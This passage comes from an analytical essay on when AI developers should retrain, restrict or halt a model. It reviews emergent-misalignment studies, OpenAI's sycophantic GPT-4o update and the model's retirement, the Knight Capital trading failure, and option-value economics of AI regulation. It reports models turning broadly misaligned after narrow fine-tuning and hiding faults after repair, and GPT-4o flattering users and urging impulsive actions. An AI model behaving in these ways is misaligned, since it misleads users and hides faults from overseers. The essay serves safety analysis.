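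Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious, from the text it first trains on. In their account, training on insecure code strengthens a malicious character because this makes insecure code more likely and so improves the model's score on the new data, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. They boosted these patterns one at a time and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in previously well-behaved models. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to the patterns, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

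#### How common the effect is

When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code training, GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of 12 other models, both with more than 200 billion weights, did so consistently. Bad advice seems to have a stronger effect than bad code. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights that gave misaligned answers more than 40 percent of the time after training on wrong advice, although over 95 percent of its answers had been aligned before. These rates come from different questions and scoring methods, so they show that a small model can be vulnerable, but not exactly how the two kinds of training compare.

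*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misalignment, but its results were highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. Misaligned models at first seemed to recover after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers equalised the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Overall, the evidence supports a real effect, but engineers cannot yet predict its size from the training data alone.

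A company trying to stop break-ins would not choose bad examples on purpose. The control experiments suggest that good examples do far less damage, but they can still do some. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 percent in one common type of model. Wang and colleagues also saw mild misalignment and some incoherence after five to ten steps of training GPT-4o on benign human-written text.

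An error in the reward can spread through a commercial product too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to the training of its optional "Nerdy" personality, which gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. This personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then and had the same habit. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a habit that is more dangerous and harder to spot could spread the same way.

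#### Repairs that hide the fault

Models repaired after emergent misalignment can still misbehave, even though the repair can look easy. After Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. But Dubiński and colleagues found that repaired models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original bad training data. For the first three models below, the resemblance was an instruction to format the answer like computer code, and for the last it was a statement that the answer was for a class.

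| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers to prompts resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with helpful conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with helpful conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 helpful conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for a legitimate purpose | Near zero | 7.1% |

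Adding good data to the bad data mostly hid the problem from ordinary tests. Training on good data afterwards worked much better, though a trace of the problem remained. The last row also shows that a control that had seemed safe in the original experiment was not entirely safe. More generally, penalising the visible signs of a fault can teach a model to hide the fault without removing it.

These findings give engineers several ways to modify a model more safely. They can test it with prompts that resemble the training data as well as ordinary ones. They can also monitor its internal patterns. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona strengthen when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in their tests. Finally, engineers can train in small steps and stop early. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models that became misaligned had first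 learned, on average, 93 percent of the intended skill. That skill was writing insecure code, so it is unclear whether a safety fix would take hold as early.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A sycophantic model flatters its users and agrees with them when it should not. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

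OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Testing changes separately is therefore not enough if they will be released together.

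Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update. The company later called this the wrong decision.

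The company's account doesn't include how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, so it is hard to say how strong their warning was. But delaying the launch would have done little harm, because users would have kept a version that already worked and OpenAI could have released the update a few weeks later. In such a case, even a vague warning may be enough to justify a delay.

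The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored it over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

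In this case, a modification caused harm and an early intervention repaired it. OpenAI acted after one weekend, before it fully understood the cause. It could do so because it still had the previous version and knew how that version behaved. If retraining had been the only fix, the choice would have been much harder, because the new training might have had its own side effects.

A staged rollout, which releases a change to a few users before everyone else, is a standard precaution against harm of this kind. OpenAI had done something similar by testing the update on a small group. The precaution failed because the company was measuring whether people liked the model, and people like being flattered. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy, to let some users try updates earlier and comment on them directly, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics are good.

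### What people lose under a restriction

Restricting a model takes something away from people who were using it harmlessly, though it can't cause side effects through training because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to an assistant is malicious, and a new filter blocks 90 percent of malicious requests and 1 percent of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it will block 90 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 111 legitimate requests for each malicious one. The filter may still be worthwhile if the malicious requests are dangerous enough.

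OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT shows how much restricting a model can matter to the people who rely on it. On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, and most users lost access to the older model. Many protested online under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

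Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13 percent described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. Some users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their work around it, and one said that losing it without notice was a huge blow to their business. About 27 percent of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model, often describing it as a friend or companion. Many users also resented being given no choice.

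*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a larger study of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, concludes that a newer model does not necessarily replace an older one for the people who use it. GPT-5 could do much of what GPT-4o did, but users could not transfer the habits and expectations they had built up around the older model.

Neither study can show how many people the removal harmed, or how badly, because both drew on posts under a protest hashtag and Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts. The case is evidence about the harm a restriction can cause but not about what it can achieve, because OpenAI presented the change as an upgrade and not as a response to an emergency.

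People's distress at losing GPT-4o was a real harm, but it may also have been a sign of the unhealthy emotional reliance that a safety intervention would aim to reduce. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), one researcher warned that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment a safety concern in itself. OpenAI had described GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o partly because it reduced this kind of reliance.

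Waiting can make this harm worse. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 chatbot users in which attachments generally formed gradually. If a company suspects that its assistant encourages unhealthy reliance, a restriction in the first month will hurt fewer people, and hurt them less, than one imposed a year later. In that case the harm from intervening grows with time, whereas in the basic example it stays at 8.

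#### The later retirement

OpenAI handled GPT-4o's final retirement differently. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had used earlier complaints to make newer models warmer and more customisable, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, the interface that connects other programs to OpenAI's models, although Wu notes that OpenAI removed one later version from it on 17 February.

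This time OpenAI went ahead despite the protests. Two weeks' notice and better replacements probably reduced the harm, but so did the fact that most users had moved to newer models by then. For a service with 100 million daily users, the figure of 0.1 percent would still mean 100,000 people. And if the figure is a share of all users, including those without a subscription, many of them could not have chosen GPT-4o even if they wanted to.

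Between the two removals, OpenAI tried a narrower restriction. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. GPT-4o stayed available for most purposes, and the restriction affected only the conversations where a mistake might be most harmful. But the switching annoyed people who found they were talking to a different model than they had thought. A company can reduce the harm from a restriction by targeting it, but it should tell users when the restriction applies.

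#### Less safeguarded substitutes

Some people respond to a restriction by finding another system. Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that users were making their own replacements. A homemade version would not switch models during a sensitive conversation unless its builder added that feature. The report is evidence that some users looked for substitutes, but it is not evidence that many did or that the substitutes harmed them.

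As when users move to a rival's assistant, this lowers *e* and so raises the threshold, and the effect is greater if the substitute is more dangerous than the original. Let *s* be the share of the dangerous use that moves to a substitute, and *r* the harm that the substitute does per use, relative to the original. A restriction that completely ends dangerous use of the original averts a share of the loss equal to

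*e* = 1 − *sr*.

Suppose the substitute is twice as dangerous as the assistant. If 10 percent of the dangerous use moves to the substitute, the restriction prevents 80 percent of the loss, and the probability of harm needed to justify it remains at 10 percent. If 30 percent moves, the restriction prevents only 40 percent of the loss, and that threshold doubles to 20 percent. If half moves, the restriction prevents none of the loss and can't be justified at any probability of harm.

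Waiting does not usually solve this problem, since users will still have substitutes next month. The company might do better to block a few dangerous functions and keep the rest of the assistant useful enough that people stay. Whether this works depends on who is likely to leave. An ordinary customer may tolerate a small inconvenience, but someone planning an attack has a strong reason to switch.

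### Whether a safe stopped state exists

Switching a system off is safe only if it has a safe stopped state, a condition in which the system and everything that depends on it can remain without doing harm. A train is in such a state when it stands on an empty track with its brakes on, but an aircraft has none until it lands, so a pilot with a faulty engine has to keep flying until then.

Stopping an AI assistant halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database could leave some records in the old database and some in the new one, with doctors unable to tell which are current. Stopping an assistant that drafts letters is easy, because the unfinished letters can wait. Pausing training also rarely causes this kind of damage, because developers usually save copies of the weights as they go, though a pause may have other drawbacks.

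On 1 August 2012, an automated system at the stockbroker Knight Capital malfunctioned, and the emergency was more dangerous because the firm had no prepared way to stop. The system was a router that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges, and it did not use AI. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

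The fault went back several years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not test whether the function still worked.
3. In late July 2012 it installed new code in place of Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a marker on incoming orders, that had once activated the old function.
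4. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

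The staff tried to find the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because orders were still arriving with the flag, which now activated Power Peg in the old code on those servers as well.

OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 succeeded because OpenAI knew that the previous version of GPT-4o worked in the service as it was then. Knight had no such version to return to. A company that keeps an old model as a backup should test it regularly with its current tools, instructions and customers, because any of these may have changed since the model was last used.

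Knight's safer option was to disconnect the router from the market. The SEC criticised the company for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion that it did not own. Disconnecting the router earlier would have left Knight with far smaller positions, though it would still have had to deal with them.

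Knight had also missed a warning. From about 8 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight had installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but this staged rollout could have limited the damage only if somebody had checked each server before moving on.

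Engineers can often design an AI assistant that carries out long tasks to stop safely. They can have it save its progress, finish or undo each step before starting the next, and hand control to a person when it stops. They also need to practise stopping it, because an untested shutdown may fail, just as an untested rollback can.

### Which harms are reasons to wait

A company can avoid some of the harm from intervening by doing the work well, but not all of it. Suppose that, of the 8 units of harm from intervening in the running example, 5 come from side effects that better tests, gradual release and a reliable rollback would prevent. A careful intervention then causes 3 units of harm, and the threshold for intervening falls from 10 percent to 3.75 percent. If the probability of harm from the assistant is 5 percent, the expected loss is 5 units for never acting, 9 for a careless intervention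 and 4 for a careful one. A company that considered only the careless intervention would wrongly conclude that it should leave the assistant alone.

Intervening carefully takes time, and the danger may grow while the company prepares. If the company needs a month to build a rollback system, it is in effect waiting for a month. It should therefore do this work before a warning arrives, when delay does little harm.

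When a model runs on its developer's computers, the side effects of retraining are mostly a reason to be careful, because the developer can restore the previous weights. They are a stronger reason to hold back if the developer plans to publish the modified weights, because it cannot recall them. Side effects can also be a reason to try something simpler first and retrain later. For example, OpenAI's change to the system prompt reduced the harm within hours and gave the company time to restore the earlier version properly.

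The loss of legitimate uses is a better argument for waiting. Notice and careful targeting can reduce this loss, but a hospital that goes without the assistant for a month can't recover the use it missed. If a more accurate test next week might show that the restriction is unnecessary, a short wait could prevent the loss entirely. The argument is weaker if people are becoming more dependent on the assistant in the meantime, and it fails if the harm is likely to occur before the test is ready.

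If a system cannot yet be stopped safely, that justifies waiting only until it can. If the assistant will finish moving the hospital's records in ten minutes, and the suspected fault is unlikely to do much harm before then, it makes sense to let it finish. Knight's router, by contrast, was trading almost 9 million unwanted shares a minute, so even an untidy stop would very probably have been better than leaving it connected while staff looked for the cause.

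## What waiting is worth when actions cannot be undone

Both the harm from an AI system and the harm from intervening can be permanent, so before choosing, the company has to consider whether it could still change course after learning more. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, first in decisions about reservoirs and wilderness and later in decisions about factories and climate policy. Their work extends the threshold rule to decisions that people can postpone.

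### Option value

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let a developer flood a valley for a reservoir, and nobody knows how much people will value the valley in 20 years. The government can refuse now and approve the reservoir later, but it cannot bring the valley back once it is flooded. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate 1974 paper, showed that comparing average costs and benefits misses this difference. Flooding the valley also destroys the chance to use whatever people learn later, so its expected benefits have to exceed its expected costs by enough to make up for that loss. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally involve some restriction of activities like this.

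Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. In one example, a firm can build a factory for $1,600 that makes one widget a year, starting at once. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will, with equal probability, rise to $300 or fall to $100, and it will stay there forever. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected profit of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $773 in today's money. The firm gives up a year's sales, but it avoids building a factory that would lose $400 if the price fell.

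Waiting is therefore worth $173 more than building now, even though building now looks profitable. The advantage depends on the firm being unable to get its $1,600 back. If it could sell the factory at cost, it would do better to build now and sell if the price fell. The advantage also depends on next year's price affecting the decision, so a firm that would build at any price gains nothing by waiting.

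### A test next month

The company's decision about its assistant has the same structure. If the probability of harm *p* is 20 percent, acting now still has an expected loss of 12, made up of 8 for the intervention and 4 for the harm it fails to prevent.

Now suppose that a test next month will show for certain whether the danger is real. Some of the damage will have happened by then, so intervening after the test averts only 60 percent of the loss instead of 80 percent. If the assistant proves safe, the company loses nothing. If it proves dangerous, the company loses 48, which is 8 for intervening plus 40 in damage that the intervention does not avert. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 48, or 9.6, which is 2.4 less than the expected loss from acting now.

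That 2.4 is the 6.4 gained from the test minus the 4 lost by delaying. Postponing the intervention by a month without learning anything would raise the expected loss from 12 to 16. The test result then lowers it to 9.6, because there is an 80 percent chance that it spares the company an unnecessary intervention, and with it a loss of 8. Economists in the tradition of Arrow and Fisher use the term quasi-option value for the 6.4, which is what the information is worth to someone who has already put off the decision. Those who follow Dixit and Pindyck usually use option value to mean the 2.4, the net advantage of waiting over acting now. The 6.4 can be positive even when waiting is a mistake, so an advocate who cites a positive option value without saying which kind has not shown that anyone should wait.

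The company's best choice is sensitive to the details:

| Case | Expected loss if the company acts now | Expected loss if it waits for the test | Acting now is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, and later action averts 60% of the loss | 12 | 9.6 | 28.6% |
| Later action averts only 40% | 12 | 13.6 | 16.7% |
| The test catches only 70% of real dangers | 12 | 12.72 | 18.3% |
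| The company can recover half of *C* if the assistant proves safe | 8.8 | 9.6 | 16.7% |

In the first case, being able to wait for a good test raises the probability needed to justify acting now from 10 percent to nearly 29 percent. In the second, delay does too much damage to justify waiting. Acting now and waiting are equally good when a later intervention averts 48 percent of the loss, and below that the company should act now.

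In the third case, the test misses some real dangers. An all-clear result lowers the probability of harm to about 7 percent, so the company reasonably does nothing, and then bears the whole loss if the result was wrong. Waiting is worthwhile only if the test catches at least 77 percent of real dangers. False alarms reduce the value of waiting less than missed dangers do. A test that caught every real danger but flagged 30 percent of safe systems as dangerous would give an expected loss of 11.52, slightly lower than the expected loss from acting now.

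In the last case, the test is still perfect, but the company can partly undo the intervention. It restricts the assistant today, and if the assistant proves safe, it lifts the restriction and recovers 4 of the 8, perhaps because customers return and resume suspended projects. By acting now, the company then loses 4 if the assistant is safe and 28 if it is dangerous, an average of 8.8. Although the company could learn the truth by waiting, it does better to act now and lift the restriction later if the assistant proves safe.

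These cases follow from one comparison. Let *e*′ be the share of the loss that a later intervention averts, and *k* the share of *C* that the company can recover if the assistant proves safe. With a perfect test, waiting is better than acting now when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *k*)*C* > *p*(*e* − *e*′)*L*.

The left side is the expected expense of an unnecessary intervention, minus whatever the company can recover. The right side is the expected loss from intervening late. In the basic case, the left side is 6.4 and the right side is 4, so the company waits. If it can recover half of *C*, the left side falls to 3.2 and the company intervenes now.

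Option value therefore supports the choice that is easier to reverse, which may be to act or to wait. Reversibility is a matter of degree. MichaelA distinguishes effects that fade once people stop sustaining them from effects that someone has to reverse actively, and he expects fading to matter more in most cases. If a company restricts its assistant for a week, customers may soon return to their old habits on their own. If the restriction lasts a year, they may move their data to another supplier, and the company would have to persuade them to move it back.

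### Why both sides appeal to option value

People who want early restrictions on AI emphasise that the harm is permanent. They point to published model weights, and to how hard it might be for a society to give up a system after reorganising its schools or hospitals around it. In their view, a restriction is like refusing permission for the reservoir, because a government can always lift the restriction later.

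Their opponents emphasise how hard the restriction is to undo. A law can outlast the reasons for passing it. A country that gives up a technological lead may not regain it, and an abandoned technology loses the engineers and suppliers who knew how to build it. They see the restriction as being like the factory, an investment that nobody should make before knowing whether it will be worthwhile.

In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) makes this second argument about AI bills. He argues that regulators hold a real option, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they see where problems arise. The benefits of a new law should therefore justify both its immediate costs and the flexibility it uses up. Rinehart is replying to the many people who see the "pacing problem", the widening gap between what a technology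 can do and what the law covers, as a reason to legislate faster.

Rinehart responds to critics who think the risks are too great to wait by arguing that the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection law and the power to recall products. He adds that rushed state laws are a poor response to speculative risks, and that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

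His point about existing powers is good. If an agency can already recall a faulty product, a legislature that waits has not left the public defenceless, and *e*′ may be close to *e*. His point about detection is much weaker, because detecting a danger helps only if there is still time to act. If the first clear evidence of a danger is the catastrophe itself, *e*′ is zero. In the running example, waiting for proof would then have an expected loss of 20, the same as never acting, compared with 12 for acting now.

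Rinehart acknowledges that keeping the government's options open also leaves companies uncertain about which rules they will face. Some of them ask for legislation to end that uncertainty. He thinks that hurrying to satisfy them with badly designed state laws could leave everyone worse off.

Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same theory. They treat AI regulation as an investment that contains options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Because AI might do near-existential harm, they think it reasonable for policymakers to err on the side of caution, provided policymakers monitor the results and are willing to reopen their decisions. In their view, a government can pass a law and keep its flexibility if the law is easy to change.

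The disagreement is therefore partly about how legislatures behave. A law that expires after two years unless legislators renew it has a higher *k* than one that creates a permanent agency. But even a law designed to expire may persist, since companies that have paid to comply with it may defend it against competitors that have not. Waiting can become permanent too. A legislature willing to act this year may lose interest before the evidence improves, and an industry that has grown tenfold will be better able to resist regulation. To settle the disagreement, both sides would have to estimate how often governments repeal unnecessary technology laws and how often they pass necessary ones too late.

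#### Competing irreversibilities

Environmental economists encountered this conflict in climate policy. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) considers a pollutant that builds up while people are still learning how harmful it is. They might emit less today to avoid permanent damage, or they might invest less in pollution control, and so emit more, to avoid buying equipment that turns out to be unnecessary.

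*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes models of when to adopt a policy that include both irreversible spending and irreversible environmental damage. A power station that fits equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits is biased towards acting now. Pollution that stays in the air for centuries is also irreversible, and ignoring this biases the comparison towards delay. Correcting for only one of these biases will usually make the decision worse.

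Theory alone cannot determine whether the economic or the environmental irreversibility is larger. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that the economic one, which comes from sunk costs and inflexible politics, is often larger. He re-examines that result for an environment with an avoidable tipping point, beyond which damage becomes irreversible. AI may have similar tipping points, such as when a company publishes a model's weights.

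Economists also disagree about how broadly irreversibility justifies holding back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. A community that badly needs income this year might reasonably flood the valley despite the value of waiting.

Widespread adoption can also make a choice of technology hard to reverse. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, recounts that early heavy-water nuclear reactors had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But nuclear submarines used light-water reactors, private companies then invested in the same design for power stations, and the alternatives fell behind. By the time people worried about the safety of light-water reactors, switching was expensive. In other cases,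 governments forced a switch, making manufacturers replace leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants with alternatives that cost more at the time.

The reactor story partly supports early intervention, because backing heavy-water designs in the 1950s might have kept a safer option available. But the lock-in began with an early choice made for military reasons. A government that picks a supposedly safer kind of AI before it understands the alternatives could make the same mistake.

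### Where the knowledge comes from

The case in which the company restricts first and recovers half of *C* assumes that evidence of safety will still arrive while few people are using the assistant. This holds if all the relevant knowledge comes from learning by waiting, which means gaining knowledge as time passes, without wider use of the technology. The company can then restrict the assistant today, learn that it is safe, and recover half of the expense, which gives the expected loss of 8.8. But if the knowledge comes only from learning by doing, which means building, deploying or scaling up the technology, the company never gets evidence that a restricted assistant is safe. It recovers nothing, so acting now costs 12 again and waiting, at 9.6, is better, even though the costs and the probability of harm have not changed.

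Three economic models of AI regulation reach different conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions on this point.

### Slow adoption while no disaster occurs

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. In their model, every sector can use either an old, safe technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability *μ* of eventually proving to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A sector using it when the disaster strikes suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and has a probability *η* of being unable to switch back to the old one.

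If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random, at an average rate *λ* per year. Each year without one therefore makes it less likely that there will ever be one. The probability falls according to

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*),

which means that the odds of a disaster shrink at the constant rate *λ*. A sector should adopt the new technology once its current gain in output exceeds *μλη* multiplied by the future losses from being stuck with it. The product *μλη* is the current yearly risk of a disaster that traps the sector. It falls as time passes without a disaster, so the safest sectors adopt first and the most dangerous ones last.

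Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial probability of 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they want to include lesser disasters. A disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back afterwards, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. Putting these values into their formula gives the following path:

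| Years without a disaster | Probability that one will ever come | Sectors using the new technology, if it improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors using it, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts very slowly and then accelerates. It takes a little over 40 years to complete with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster-growing one.

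In this model, a more promising technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes being stuck with it worse. Faster growth also means that most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years takes away only a small part of it. The table shows an exception in the early years, when the faster-growing technology spreads slightly sooner because it quickly becomes much better than the old one.

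Private companies would adopt the new technology too fast, because they do not bear all the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about the damage in each one. A cruder alternative is to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date and let the others choose freely. Acemoglu and Lensman show that this can always improve on no regulation.

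The figure of 40 years depends heavily on the assumed speed of learning. If a disaster took an average of five years to appear instead of 20, adoption of the slower-growing technology would be complete in about 21 years under the same formula. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right values. They also leave out risk aversion and regulations that might make faster adoption safe by preventing misuse directly.

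The most questionable assumption is that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make it mostly for simplicity, though they think many misuses can become apparent before a technology is in full use. This is plausible for a flaw researchers can find in a laboratory, but much less so for the assistant's tendency to break into networks if that tendency appears only with unusual customers. Twenty years without an incident would be weak evidence of safety if nobody had used the assistant during them. They recognise that early adoption may help people learn or may increase the risk, and leave experiments in a few sectors to later research.

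### Faster adoption to reveal harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people learn whether AI is harmful by using it. In his model, a regulator chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the probability of discovering this by the end of the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so a regulator that allows no adoption learns nothing.

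Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and if it is harmful, it also does damage of 4. A payoff in the second period is worth 90 percent as much as one in the first. If the regulator could learn nothing, it should adopt AI only when the probability of harm is below 25 percent. Now let that probability be 30 percent:

1. Full adoption in the first period has an expected payoff of 1 − (0.3 × 4), a loss of 0.2.
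2. By the end of the period, the regulator knows whether AI is harmful, and abandons it if so.
3. There is a 70 percent chance that AI is safe, in which case the second period is worth 0.9. This adds an expected 0.63.
4. The total is a gain of 0.43, so full adoption is better than none.

With these numbers, the chance to learn raises the highest acceptable probability of harm from 25 percent to about 39 percent. (The general formula printed in the January 2024 manuscript gives a higher figure because it has a minus sign where the manuscript's payoffs require a plus.) A regulator who is somewhat pessimistic about AI should therefore still adopt it quickly, to learn whether it is harmful.

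This argument holds only if adoption is reversible. If a sector that adopts AI can never stop, learning that AI is harmful comes too late for that sector. If the probability of harm is 20 percent, a regulator who could learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere, while one who can learn by doing should start with about 69 percent of the economy and expand to the rest if no harm appears. At 26 percent, a regulator who could learn nothing would reject AI, but one who can learn should try it in about 47 percent of the economy.

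Gans compares these results with learning by waiting, which he calls "lab learning". The table shows how each kind of learning affects adoption in the first period, compared with no learning. An optimist here is a regulator who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, but faster for a pessimist who could still change their mind |
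| By waiting | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The case for delay depends on irreversibility as well as on learning by waiting. If people could abandon AI at any time, a regulator would have no reason to postpone a technology that looked beneficial, even if waiting were the only way to learn more about it.

Which kind of learning is more realistic depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, because these behave much the same in use as in testing. They are worse at predicting how millions of people will change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but have broader effects once everyone uses it. Generative AI might at first demotivate students by making assessment harder, but later give them better ways to learn. Early evidence could therefore make a technology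 look safer or more harmful than it turns out to be.

The model fits harms that are limited and visible. Gans has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he assumes that the damage stops as soon as people stop using AI. If the damage in the example were 100 instead of 4, the highest acceptable probability of harm would fall from 39 percent to below 2 percent. Society would have to suffer the harm once to discover it, and even one catastrophe may be too many. He also assumes that regulators act as soon as they discover harm, and he leaves out competition between companies and countries.

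In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans extends the argument to two competing technologies, where people learn only about the ones they use. He finds that when the leading technology might be harmful, it can be better to put more research into it, so that its benefits exceed its harms even in the bad case, than to fund the alternative as a precaution. He also prefers making companies liable for harm afterwards to banning a technology in advance, since liability leads them to consider possible harm.

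Gans's analysis caps the possible harm at twice the gain from a single advance in the technology. Liability is much less effective for larger harms, because a bankrupt company cannot pay for a catastrophe. Liability may also discourage useful work. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability.

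#### What a slower pace adds

A slower pace would do little good if harm could be discovered only through use and companies could respond at once. The flaw described earlier, which causes one break-in per ten million tasks, would cause its first break-in after an average of ten months at one million tasks a month, or three days at 100 million a month. If the company finds and removes the flaw immediately afterward, it suffers one break-in either way, but its customers wait much longer for the benefits at the slower pace.

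The result changes if the company needs a month to notice the break-in and trace its cause. It can expect another 0.1 break-ins in that month at the slower pace and another ten at the faster pace. The case for going slowly therefore depends on how long the company takes to respond, as well as on what people learn as time passes. The case is stronger still if one break-in could be catastrophic, because the extra time might allow better tests to find the flaw before any customer encounters it.

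Small pilots are much better at revealing common flaws than rare ones. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing this flaw at least once, the company has to observe about 30 million tasks, which takes two and a half years at one million a month.

### A speed limit that adjusts

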